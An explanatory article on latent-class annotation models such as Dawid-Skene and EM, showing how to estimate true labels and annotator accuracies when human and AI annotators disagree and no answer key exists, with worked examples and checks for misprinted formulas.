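# Estimating the true label from disagreeing human and AI annotators

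## The problem: several annotators, no answer key

Latent-class models of annotation are statistical methods for cases where several fallible sources have labelled the same items and disagree, and nobody has an answer key. The sources may be doctors, laboratory tests, paid online workers or AI models. The methods estimate the correct label for each item and the reliability of each source together, using only the labels the sources gave.

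Suppose four radiologists examine a suspicious patch on a mammogram and answer "no", meaning no cancer, while a computer program answers "yes". Most hospitals would go with the radiologists, and most of the time they would probably be right to. To justify siding with the program, it would help to know that it is better at this job than the radiologists, and by how much. But the usual way to find that out is to compare its answers with those of radiologists, whose accuracy is also in question.

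We call the patch an *item*. The radiologists and the program are *annotators*, a word that covers any source of labels, human or machine, and each answer is a *vote*. The *true label* is the correct answer, cancer or no cancer, whether or not anyone ever learns it.

### Votes, error rates and independence

A *majority vote* gives the item whatever label most annotators chose, here "no". It treats all annotators as equally good. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, point out that if one expert is outnumbered by novices who all make the same mistake, the majority vote picks the novices' wrong label. The obvious remedy is to give the expert more weight, but that requires measuring how good each annotator is, and it is not clear how to do that without an answer key.

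Latent-class models describe each annotator by a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each possible true label. With two labels, two numbers summarize the table. *Sensitivity* is the share of true "yes" items that the annotator labels "yes", and *specificity* is the share of true "no" items labeled "no". A radiologist who catches 80 of 100 cancers and clears 90 of 100 healthy patches has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. These two numbers are more informative than a single accuracy because people make one kind of error more often than the other. A radiologist who suspects cancer everywhere will seldom miss one, so their "no" is more reliable than their "yes".

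Once the matrices are known, the label chosen by a minority of annotators can turn out to be more probable. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two annotators vote for label 1 and one votes for label 2. The first two are mediocre and answer "1" in 40% and 30% of cases where the true label is 2. The third is good and correctly labels 90% of true 1s and 80% of true 2s. Label 2 is also four times as common as label 1 in the data. Combining these probabilities gives label 1 only an 11% chance of being correct. The difference in label frequency explains only part of this result, because label 1 would still have only about a 34% chance if both labels were equally common.

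The multiplication is valid only under *conditional independence*, which means that once the true label is fixed, knowing that one annotator erred does not change the probability that another did. If the patch is cancerous, learning that one radiologist missed it should not make it more likely that the next one did. Raykar and colleagues make this assumption but concede in a footnote that it is not true in general, since nearly all radiologists will spot an advanced cancer.

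In the mammogram example, the same votes and accuracies can lead to opposite labels, depending on whether the annotators' errors are related. Suppose that each radiologist is right 74% of the time and the program 95%, whatever the true label is, and that half of such patches are cancerous. If the errors are unrelated, each radiologist's "no" multiplies the odds that the patch is healthy by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and all four together multiply them by about 66. The program's "yes" multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The patch is therefore healthy with a probability of 78%. Now suppose instead that the four radiologists trained together and always make the same mistakes. Their four votes then carry only as much information as one, so the odds are nearly 7 to 1 that the patch is cancerous, a probability of 87%.

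### What agreement with humans measures

Those accuracies have to be estimated, normally by scoring each annotator against a *reference label*, the label that the scorer treats as correct. A reference label may be wrong. A *verified label* has been settled by evidence other than annotators' judgment, which for the patch would be a biopsy. Raykar and colleagues explain that because biopsies are expensive, invasive and sometimes dangerous, developers of diagnostic software often use radiologists' opinions instead. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined error-free standard.

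Scoring the program against the majority of the four radiologists can count correct answers as errors. If the patch is cancerous, the program has found a cancer that four doctors missed, but it is marked wrong. The same happens on every item where the program is right and most of the humans are wrong. A program that copied the majority, mistakes included, would score 100%. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) noted that a computer's diagnostic errors look inflated when the scorer takes a physician's diagnosis as correct, and cited a 1971 study of computer-guided diagnosis of asthma.

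Agreement statistics do not measure accuracy. The most common, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But annotators who make the same mistakes also agree, which raises kappa. Passonneau and Carpenter mention the extreme case of two annotators who agree perfectly but are always wrong. Walter and Irwig note that observers who agree least with the majority are not necessarily less accurate, because they may be using different criteria.

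A model could agree with people more than they agree with each other because it labels more accurately, or because it has merely learned what the typical person answers. In the second case, it would be wrong wherever the typical person is wrong. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which presents a large collection of web text, had six people sort 1,150 documents by subject, type and level, and compared their labels with those of two strong AI models. Each of the six agreed more with the models than with the other people, and either explanation would fit this result. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a benchmark of AI models that grade other systems' answers, found that some models agree with human annotators more consistently than the humans agree among themselves. The benchmark cannot determine whether this reflects greater capability or a loss of nuance.

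This matters more now that a model may be the best annotator available. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) reports the finding in its title, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, concludes that human labels can no longer serve as an unquestioned standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives three possible explanations when a model and a human reference differ: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the instructions allow more than one defensible reading. Comparing the two labels cannot show which explanation is correct.

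### Where the models come from

The mathematics began in social science. According to *Latent class analysis*, by Magidson, Vermunt and Madura, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed the technique in 1950 as a way to build typologies from yes-or-no data. It was not meant to find right answers. The encyclopedia entry *Latent Structure* uses the example of a respondent who answers 50 yes-or-no questions. The model assumes that respondents fall into a few hidden classes and that, within a class, the answers to different questions are statistically unrelated, so any correlation in the survey comes from mixing the classes. Leo Goodman made the method workable in 1974 by fitting it with maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable.

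A similar problem arises when clinicians record the same patient differently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to use an iterative procedure, the EM algorithm, to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's "true" response is unavailable. Their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. The doctors correspond to the survey questions, and the unknown correct answer corresponds to the social type.

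A *latent class* is the unobserved category that a model infers for an item from the votes. Lazarsfeld's classes were groupings that explained patterns in the data. Statisticians later began to treat the class as the true label without changing the equations. If the votes agree for some reason other than the truth, such as a mistake that most annotators share, the model can infer a class that is not the true label.

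Epidemiologists took up the approach for tests that lack a perfect standard of comparison. Hui and Walter proved that two imperfect tests are enough, provided that one gives both to two populations in which the disease is unequally common and that the tests' errors are independent. That should be reasonable, they wrote, for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example was less comfortable, since it used two skin tests for tuberculosis, both applied to the arm. It came out well all the same. The model put the share of infected people that each test misses at 3.4% and 3.1%; among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a bacterial culture had proven, the shares were 3.0% and 3.3%. (The proven cases came from the same sanatorium study that supplied one of the two populations, so the check is not as independent as one would like.)

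Cheap online labour then brought the models into computing. Services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk could collect labels from thousands of strangers of unknown skill, and researchers needed a way to identify the careful ones. Passonneau and Carpenter used Dawid and Skene's model to determine which sense of a word a sentence used, with up to 25 online annotators for each occurrence. The equations don't require an annotator to be a person, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) states the model for "human workers or machine classifiers". More recently, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends running Dawid and Skene's model with each AI model entered as an annotator. However, *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which tests groups of AI models on accounting documents, warns that AI models with common training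 data violate the assumption of conditional independence in Dawid and Skene's model.

### There must be a fact to recover

Estimating a true label makes sense only if the item has one. A patch on a mammogram is either cancerous or not, but a label for whether a joke is funny only records what people think. If four people find the joke flat and a program returns "funny", there is no further fact that could make the program right. The model will still run on such data and give probabilities to several decimal places.

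Much real annotation lies somewhere between the joke and the tumour. Nakamura and colleagues took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had three trained people, 13 AI models and a pool of crowd workers classify them under the same written rules (the crowd workers saw only 20 texts per study). Agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.87 for negative campaigning but no better than chance for emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no true label to recover. But some of the disagreement came from imprecise rules. When they rewrote one study's rules more precisely, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. An investigator can therefore sometimes ensure that a text has a true label by asking a more definite question.

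High agreement among AI annotators can't replace an answer key. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot, the human readers agreed at a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading AI models from different companies reached 0.60. The paper concludes that no judge can be validated "against a reference that does not exist". That seems right about validation against those readers, but people can disagree about a question that has a true answer, as radiologists do about tumours. A better test of whether a true answer exists is whether evidence other than more opinions could settle the question, even if nobody will pay to collect it.

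### Two crowds

We can quantify the difficulty with two hypothetical crowds, using figures calculated from assumed accuracies. In both crowds, five humans and one machine label every item with one of two equally common labels. Each human is right on 74% of items and the machine on 95%. The machine's errors are independent of the humans' errors.

In the *independent-errors crowd*, the humans' errors are also independent of one another. In the *shared-misconception crowd*, they fall mostly on the same fifth of the items. Each human is right only 10% of the time on that fifth and 90% of the time on the rest, which again averages to 74%. The crowds differ only in whether the humans tend to err on the same items.

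The machine agrees with any single human on 71.6% of items in both crowds, but scoring everyone against the human majority gives different results in each. In the independent-errors crowd, the majority is right on 88.6% of items, and the machine scores 84.7%. Out of 1,000 items, 153 of the machine's answers are marked wrong, although 109 of those are correct. The machine still outscores the humans, who get 77.1% each even with their own votes counted in the majority. In the shared-misconception crowd, the machine's score drops to 76.5% and every human's rises to 90.2%, so the machine ranks last even though it is the most accurate annotator.

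## Fitting the Dawid-Skene model

The Dawid-Skene model estimates the probability of each possible label for each item together with the annotators' error rates. This avoids the flaw in scoring annotators against the majority vote, which treats the majority as correct. An annotator looks reliable if their votes match the probable labels, and a label looks probable if reliable annotators voted for it. Because each set of estimates depends on the other, the fitting procedure updates them in turn until they stop changing.

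### The model

Suppose that J annotators label I items and that there are K possible labels. The model uses four kinds of quantity:

- yᵢⱼ is the vote of annotator j on item i. These votes are the only data.
- zᵢ is the latent class of item i, which nobody observes.
- πₖ is the frequency of class k, the share of all items that belong to it.
- θⱼ(l | k) is the probability that annotator j votes l on an item of class k. These probabilities make up the annotator's confusion matrix, with one row for each class, and each row adds up to 1.

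The model assumes that an item's class is drawn at random according to the frequencies π, and that each annotator's vote is then drawn from the row of their matrix that belongs to that class. If item i were known to be of class k, conditional independence would let us multiply the annotators' probabilities together. Since the class is unknown, the model takes this product for every class and adds the results, each weighted by the frequency of the class:

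P(votes on item i) = ∑ₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

The product runs over the annotators who labelled the item, so nobody has to label everything. Multiplying across items gives the *likelihood*, the probability of all the votes together:

L(π, θ) = ∏ᵢ ∑ₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

Fitting the model means finding the frequencies and matrices that maximize L. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, identifies the expression for L with equation 2.7 of the 1979 paper. The formula treats an AI model as another annotator j, with no initial assumption that it is more accurate than the others.

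### The EM algorithm

Neither the true classes nor the annotators' confusion matrices are known, so the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm alternates between estimating each from the other. It uses Bayes' rule and the current matrices to calculate the probability of each class for each item, then re-estimates the matrices by counting the annotators' labels, weighted by those probabilities.

It begins with a rough guess at Tᵢₖ, the probability that item i belongs to class k. The share of annotators who voted for k will do. The *M-step* then counts as if these probabilities were fractions of items, so that an item with a 75% chance of being "yes" counts as three quarters of a "yes" item and one quarter of a "no" item:

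πₖ = (sum of Tᵢₖ over all items) / I

θⱼ(l | k) = (sum of Tᵢₖ over the items that j labelled l) / (sum of Tᵢₖ over all the items that j labelled)

The *E-step* uses the new frequencies and matrices to recalculate the class probabilities:

Tᵢₖ = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) / P(votes on item i)

The two steps repeat until the numbers settle. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, restate the 1979 estimators in this form.

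No pass of EM can lower the likelihood. Gao and Zhou (2016) explain why in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*. Both steps increase the same function of class probabilities and error rates, one by adjusting the probabilities and the other by adjusting the error rates, and the highest point of that function is also the highest point of the likelihood. EM can still stop at a lower local maximum, so when Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure", "sure" applies only to reaching some local maximum.

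### One pass by hand

The table shows invented yes (Y) or no (N) votes from four annotators, A, B, C and D, on six items. The last three columns give each item's probability of "yes" at the start and after each of two passes.

| Item | A | B | C | D | Share of yes votes | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | Y | Y | Y | 100% | 98% | >99% |
| 2 | Y | Y | N | Y | 75% | 95% | 99% |
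| 3 | Y | N | N | Y | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 4 | N | Y | N | N | 25% | 7% | <1% |
| 5 | N | N | Y | N | 25% | 4% | <1% |
| 6 | N | N | N | N | 0% | 1% | <1% |

Item 3 is a tie, so a majority vote cannot settle it.

The M-step comes first. The yes shares add up to 2.75 out of six items, which puts the frequency of "yes" at 46%. A voted "yes" on items 1, 2 and 3, whose yes shares add up to 2.25, so A's sensitivity is 2.25/2.75, or 82%. The no shares add up to 3.25, of which 2.5 comes from items A voted "no" on, so A's specificity is 2.5/3.25, or 77%. D voted exactly as A did, so D's figures are the same. Sensitivity and specificity are 73% and 69% for B, and 45% and 77% for C.

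The E-step next computes the probability that item 3 is "yes", given that A and D voted "yes" and B and C voted "no". If the class is "yes", B and C both missed it, and the product is 0.458 × 0.818 × 0.273 × 0.545 × 0.818, or 0.0456. If the class is "no", A and D both raised a false alarm, and the product is 0.542 × 0.231 × 0.692 × 0.769 × 0.231, or 0.0154. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.0456/(0.0456 + 0.0154), about 75%. "Yes" is more probable despite the tied vote because A and D sided with the majority on all five other items, while B disagreed with it once and C twice.

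After a third pass, the probability of "yes" for item 3 exceeds 99.9%. The algorithm's final estimates are that A and D are always right and B is right two times in three. C's votes have no influence, because C votes "yes" on one in three "yes" items and one in three "no" items. Passonneau and Carpenter call an annotator whose votes don't depend on the true label a spam annotator, and the model automatically gives such votes no weight. Six items are far too few to show that anyone is always right, and A and D would look just as accurate if D had copied A.

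### Misprints in the update formulas

Anyone programming these updates from a later paper should test them first, because several published versions contain errors. In the appendix to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, the denominator of the confusion-matrix update runs over all items, including those the annotator never saw. This is harmless if every annotator labels every item. But if an annotator happened to label 80% of the "yes" items and 20% of the "no" items, each of their votes would multiply the odds of "yes" by an extra factor of four, even when the vote is "no". Another appendix of the same paper wrongly calls the class probabilities "item difficulties". An older edition of Stan's chapter has a smaller error in the line that describes how a vote arises, which picks the row of the matrix by the frequency of the item's class instead of by the class itself. The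 likelihood and the program further down the page are correct.

Gao and Zhou use the *one-coin model*, which replaces each annotator's confusion matrix with a single accuracy pⱼ, the same for every class. The M-step then simply sets an annotator's new accuracy to the average probability, over the items, that their vote was right. The paper first gives this formula correctly but drops a "1 −" when repeating it later. With that error, the annotator's votes cancel out, and everyone receives the same accuracy, the estimated share of items whose label is 1.

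Two checks catch most such errors. Each row of an updated matrix should add up to 1, and the update should reduce to ordinary counting when every class probability is 0 or 1.

### Votes as weights

With two equally common labels, the one-coin model becomes a voting rule. As in the mammogram example, a "yes" vote from an annotator with accuracy p multiplies the odds of "yes" by p/(1 − p), since the vote has probability p if the item is "yes" and 1 − p if it is "no". A "no" vote divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

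log odds of "yes" = (sum of log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) over the yes voters) − (sum of log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) over the no voters)

A vote from an annotator with accuracy p therefore has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), and the label with the greater total weight wins. An annotator who guesses has an accuracy of 50% and a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. With natural logarithms, 60% accuracy gives a weight of 0.41, 90% gives 2.20 and 99% gives 4.60.

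Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, write the full Dawid-Skene model as a weighted vote too. A label's score is the logarithm of its frequency plus, for each vote, the logarithm of that vote's probability if the label were true. As Passonneau and Carpenter stress, a vote's weight now depends on what the annotator said as well as on who said it. Suppose the radiologist who suspects cancer everywhere has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. Their "yes" weighs log(0.95/0.50), or 0.64, while their "no" weighs log(0.50/0.05), or 2.30. Even a mistaken vote can be informative. In Passonneau and Carpenter's data on word meanings, when one annotator chose the first dictionary sense of "help", the model often inferred that the sixth was correct.

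### When the outvoted machine wins

In the independent-errors crowd, each human is 74% accurate and has a weight of 1.05. The machine is 95% accurate and has a weight of 2.94, slightly less than three humans combined. The table shows the results when the machine's label matches that of the human minority or of no human.

| Human split | Weight of the majority | Weight of the machine's side | Label chosen | Probability that it is right |
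|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 3.14 | 5.04 | the machine's | 87% |
| 4–1 | 4.18 | 3.99 | the majority's | 55% |
| 5–0 | 5.23 | 2.94 | the majority's | 91% |

So when the machine disagrees with the human majority, the weighted vote gives the machine's label if the humans split 3–2 and the humans' label if they split 4–1 or 5–0. Over many items, the human majority is right 88.6% of the time, the machine alone 95% and the weighted vote 96.3%.

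Out of 10,000 items, the machine's label overrides a 3–2 human majority on 1,051 and is correct on 914 of those. The humans override the machine on 478 items, where they vote against it 4–1 or 5–0. They correct its label on 306 of these and replace a correct label with a wrong one on the other 172. Adding the humans to the machine therefore gives a net gain of only 134 correct labels, which is small partly because each human is wrong on more than a quarter of the items.

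The verdict on 4–1 splits is fragile, since it would reverse if the machine's accuracy were above 95.8% or the humans' were below 72.7%. Even with a complete answer key, 1,000 items are enough to estimate an accuracy of 74% only to within about three percentage points, so an investigator could seldom be sure which side the rule should favour. The choice hardly matters, though, because a label with a 55% chance of being right is close to a toss-up. The machine would need an accuracy of about 99.5% to overrule five unanimous humans.

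These figures assume the accuracies are known. EM has to estimate them from the votes, starting from vote shares in which the humans outnumber the machine five to one. In this crowd, it still finds that the machine is more accurate. With so many items that chance plays no part, the first pass of the one-coin model puts the machine at 76% and the humans at 70%, which gives the machine enough weight to decide 3–2 splits among the humans. The next four passes raise its estimate to 87%, 92%, 93% and 94%, and it continues towards 95%. The humans' estimate reaches 74% on the second pass and stays within a percentage point of that. Because the humans' mistakes are scattered, even a crude first guess is right often enough to show that the machine tends to agree with the better-supported answer. The next section considers whether the votes always contain enough information to recover the accuracies.

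### Starting values

A poor start can leave EM on the wrong peak of the likelihood, as the six-item example shows. Suppose the algorithm starts from a majority vote that gives each item a single label, with a coin toss to break the tie on item 3. If the coin gives "yes", A and D are immediately estimated to be perfect, and item 3 stays "yes". If it gives "no", only items 1 and 2 count as "yes", and since B voted "yes" on both, B's estimated sensitivity is 100%. An annotator with 100% sensitivity never votes "no" on an item whose true label is "yes". B voted "no" on item 3, so item 3 stays "no" on every later pass.

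The six items' votes are about ten times as probable under the first solution as under the second. This difference in likelihood is why investigators run EM from several random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Starting from vote shares avoids the dependence on a random start. An investigator can also start from what is already known about the annotators' accuracies, for example from an earlier project, or from a few items with verified labels.

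Restarting the fit can't resolve one ambiguity. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the likelihood unchanged. With the labels swapped, accuracies of 26% for each human and 5% for the machine fit the votes of the independent-errors crowd exactly as well as the true labels and accuracies do. Gao and Zhou choose between the two solutions by assuming that the annotators are right more than half the time on average. Starting the fit from the votes usually has the same effect without an explicit assumption. The assumption is mild for most tasks, but it doesn't come from the data, and Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model can't separate truth from lies if too many annotators are adversarial.

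Gao and Zhou also propose a cleverer starting point, based on how often each annotator votes 1. If 70% of items are truly 1, an annotator who is 90% accurate will vote 1 on 66% of them, so one can calculate the annotator's accuracy from the 66%. They prove that with this starting point, the error rate of the one-coin model shrinks exponentially as annotators are added, under certain conditions. One is that the two labels are not equally common. When they are, everyone votes 1 about half the time regardless of skill, so the method would not help with either of the two crowds.

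Speed is a lesser concern, but Sinha and colleagues offer a faster "hard" version of the algorithm. At every pass, it replaces the fractional probabilities with a single best label for each item, and it stops when the class frequencies barely change. On their test data, it converged up to 7.84 times faster than the original, with similar accuracy. The six-item example suggests caution with small data sets, where labels chosen in early passes are difficult to undo. Sinha and colleagues also offer a hybrid that combines the hard version's speed with the original's better fit.

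### Rare labels and small samples

The problem in that example was the estimate of exactly 100% for B's sensitivity. Gao and Zhou point out that in the one-coin model, the algorithm gets stuck when it estimates an accuracy as 0 or 1. If it treats an annotator as infallible, every label must match their votes, so the next M-step estimates their accuracy as 1 again. Gao and Zhou's remedy is to keep each accuracy a small distance from 0 and 1.

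*Smoothing* is the more common remedy, which means adding imaginary votes to the counts. Passonneau and Carpenter added a small fraction of a vote to each cell, mainly to avoid dividing zero by zero in a row of the matrix when an annotator had labelled no examples of a rare word sense. Stan's chapter suggests a stronger prior, meaning an assumption about the parameters made before seeing the votes. For two labels, it is like adding five right answers and one wrong one for each annotator in each class, together with three items of each class. With these counts added on every pass in the six-item example, item 3 settles at a probability of about 83% for "yes" instead of almost 100%, which is far more sensible for so few items. The prior also favours annotators who do better than chance, which helps rule out the mirror-image solution.

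With few items, the choice between full matrices and the one-coin model can matter more than smoothing. A full matrix has two free numbers for two labels but 182 for 14 labels, which is how many dictionary senses of the noun "life" annotators used in Passonneau and Carpenter's corpus. An investigator has to estimate these numbers separately for each annotator. The estimates are least precise for rare classes. Even if the true labels were known, 20 items of a class would fix a sensitivity of 80% only to within about 18 percentage points either way. The one-coin model needs far less data because it pools all the classes.

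The one-coin model's drawback is that it assumes errors in both directions are equally likely. In a screening task where 90% of items are "no", an annotator who votes "no" nine times out of ten without looking is right on 82% of the items. The voting rule for equally common labels would give that accuracy a weight of 1.52, more than an honest human with 74% accuracy receives in the independent-errors crowd. A full matrix shows that the votes are unrelated to the truth and gives them no weight. The one-coin model is therefore reasonable when there are few items, the labels are about equally common and no annotator leans strongly toward one label. Otherwise, a full matrix with smoothing is better.

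### What the probabilities mean

For each item, the fitted model gives the *posterior probability* of each class, which is its probability given the votes. In the independent-errors crowd, this probability matches how often the label is right. Among items where the machine and two humans oppose three humans, the model gives the machine's label a probability of 87%, and that label is right on 87% of them. The match is guaranteed only because the crowd was built to satisfy the model's assumptions and the accuracies are exact.

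Standard EM also treats its estimated matrices as exact, which makes the probabilities too confident when data are scarce. Stan instead draws many plausible sets of matrices and averages the class probabilities over them. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that this averaging would add substantial uncertainty for data sets the size of theirs.

Averaging does not help if conditional independence fails. The model multiplies votes together as if they were independent, which quickly produces extreme probabilities. If 25 annotators, each 74% accurate, split 15 to 10 on an item with two equally common labels, the model gives the majority's label a probability of 99.5%. Passonneau and Carpenter's items had up to 25 votes each. For 42 of their 45 words, at least 80% of the inferred labels had a probability above 99%, although trained annotators had often agreed poorly on the same words. They take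 these figures as evidence of quality, but they also note that correlated answers should widen the margins of error. They left item difficulty, one source of such correlation, out of their model for simplicity.

Sinha and colleagues defend the independence assumption by arguing that crowd workers generally don't know each other and can't see each other's answers. That rules out copying, but two strangers can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues call the assumption debatable but note that the model has been very useful in practice. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, object that the model fails to reproduce the distribution of votes in real rating data. They describe what their own extended model infers as a "consensus" category, which is a weaker claim than truth.

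Gao and Zhou compare the Dawid-Skene estimate with majority voting. When most of the crowd are guessing, the majority vote stays unreliable however many people join, while the Dawid-Skene estimate can still converge on the truth. But the majority vote is more robust when the model's assumptions are wrong. The model's weights can let one accurate machine overrule three humans, but those weights are reliable only to the extent that the humans made their errors independently.

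## When agreement patterns reveal the most accurate annotator

EM recovered the accuracies in the independent-errors crowd even though it started from vote shares in which the humans outnumbered the machine five to one. It could do this because, when errors are independent, the rate at which two annotators agree depends only on their accuracies. With three or more annotators, we can work out each accuracy from the agreement rates without an answer key.

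### From agreement to accuracy

If a "yes" vote is coded as +1 and a "no" vote as −1, the product of two annotators' votes on an item is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The average product over many items equals the share on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Two annotators who agree on 80% of items have an average product of 0.6, and two who each vote by coin toss have an average product of about zero.

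Suppose that the two labels are equally common and that each annotator is as accurate on one as on the other. Call the two accuracies p and q. The annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, and they disagree when only one is right. If their errors are independent, the average product is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

An annotator's *edge*, 2p − 1, measures how far they are from guessing. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. The average product of two annotators' votes is therefore the product of their edges.

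A single pair gives one equation with two unknown edges, which is not enough. But three annotators form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns. If the edges are a, b and c, the average products are ab, ac and bc, and we can isolate a:

a² = (ab × ac) / bc

*Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extends this formula to any number of labels and uses it to choose starting values for EM. For each annotator, the method uses the two others whose votes are most strongly related to each other. This keeps the denominator away from zero, where small sampling errors would have a large effect.

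In the independent-errors crowd, two humans agree on 61.5% of items, so their average product is 0.2304. A human and the machine agree on 71.6%, which gives 0.432. For the machine and any two humans, the formula gives

machine's edge² = (0.432 × 0.432) / 0.2304 = 0.81

The machine's edge is 0.9, and its accuracy is 95%. For a human, the squared edge is 0.432 × 0.2304 / 0.432 = 0.2304, so the edge is 0.48 and the accuracy is 74%. These are the accuracies we used to build the crowd.

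### Humans who agree more with the machine than with each other

If errors are independent, a human's average product with another annotator is the human's edge times that annotator's edge. As long as the human does better than guessing, these products rank the other annotators by accuracy. Under these conditions, if every human agrees more with the machine than with any other human, the machine is the most accurate annotator.

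Two people who are each right 74% of the time agree on only 61.5% of items. Each is wrong on 26% of items, and the other is right on about three quarters of those, so each person's errors cause disagreements on about 19% of items, or 38.5% for both together. When a human is paired with the machine, most disagreements come from the human's errors alone. Even a perfect machine would agree with each human on only 74% of items, the human's own accuracy, so an agreement rate of 71.6% is close to the highest that any annotator could reach with these humans.

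The annotation check in *Essential-Web v1.0* found the same pattern in real data. Three people labelled half of the 1,150 documents and three others labelled the other half, so each person can be compared with two colleagues and with both AI models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the average kappa over four categories: subject, document type, reasoning depth and education level.

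| Person | Closest colleague | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| E | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| F | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The two models agreed with each other at 0.81. *Essential-Web v1.0* uses the comparison to justify scoring its smaller labelling models against strong AI models instead of people.

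We can also roughly estimate each annotator's kappa with the true labels. If the labels are equally common and wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong labels, the kappa between two annotators is also a product, here of each one's kappa with the true labels. Applying the three-annotator formula to the table's data puts the people between 0.56 and 0.81 and the models between 0.87 and 1.01, depending on which two people serve as the comparison. A kappa above 1 is impossible, so sampling error or a false assumption must have distorted at least that figure. The same calculation predicts a kappa of 0.83 to 0.97 between the two models, slightly higher than the observed value. This isn't surprising, since the study let annotators give two labels and its version of kappa counted any overlap as agreement, which the formula does not allow for.

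The pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the models were more accurate. The study had no verified labels, and the formula measures accuracy against whatever answer the votes scatter around, which may only be what the typical person would say. For a category such as reasoning depth, some documents probably have no true label. The inference also fails if the people tended to make the same errors, which the next section discusses.

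### How many annotators, and how many populations

A model is *identifiable* if unlimited data would leave only one possible set of parameter values. Dawid and Skene did not prove this for their model. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) reports that researchers settled the question satisfactorily only decades later, beginning with special cases such as two labels.

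Two annotators are normally too few to show which is more accurate. Suppose we had only one human and the machine, and they agreed on 71.6% of items. The human could be 74% accurate and the machine 95%, or the reverse, or both could be about 83% accurate. With more items, we would only measure the agreement rate more precisely.

The same conclusion holds for full confusion matrices. With two labels and two annotators, there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the frequency of "yes". The votes can fall into four combinations, but the frequencies of these must add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers. A third annotator raises the number of unknowns to seven and the number of combinations to eight, which supply seven independent numbers, just enough to solve for the unknowns. But all three annotators must contribute information. If the third one guesses,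 their votes provide no information about the other two, and the problem remains unsolvable.

Two annotators are enough in Hui and Walter's design, which applies the same two tests to two populations. Each population provides three independent frequencies of test results, six in total. There are also six unknowns: each test's sensitivity and specificity, which stay the same across populations, and the disease rate in each population. The two disease rates must differ, because otherwise the second population only repeats the information from the first.

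A hospital with one radiologist and one program could try this with patches from a screening clinic and from a cancer referral centre. However, the method works only if each annotator's error rates are the same in both places. Cancers at a referral centre are probably more advanced and easier to see, so both annotators would miss fewer of them. Using separate error rates for each population would raise the number of unknowns from six to ten.

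### Which side is right

The three-annotator formula gives the square of an edge, so it cannot determine the sign. EM has the same ambiguity, since the reversed accuracies of 26% and 5% fit the votes equally well. Adding annotators does not help, because reversing the sign of every edge leaves every product unchanged.

The votes do show who is on the same side. Two annotators with edges of opposite sign have a negative average product, which means that they disagree more often than they agree. What the votes cannot show is which side tells the truth. Shah and Zhou (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list three assumptions that researchers use to settle this, any one of which is enough:

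- every annotator is right at least half the time;
- the annotators' average accuracy is at least half;
- one particular annotator, named in advance, is right at least half the time.

The choice of assumption matters if most people get the questions wrong. Suppose the questions are so misleading that each of the five humans is right on only 26% of them, still with independent errors, while the machine is right on 95%. The average accuracy is then 37.5%, so assuming that the average is at least half would select the reversed solution, in which the humans are 74% accurate and the machine 5%. Requiring every annotator to be right at least half the time would rule out both solutions, which would at least expose the problem. Only assuming that the machine in particular is right at least half the time selects the correct solution, and an investigator would need outside evidence to justify that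 assumption.

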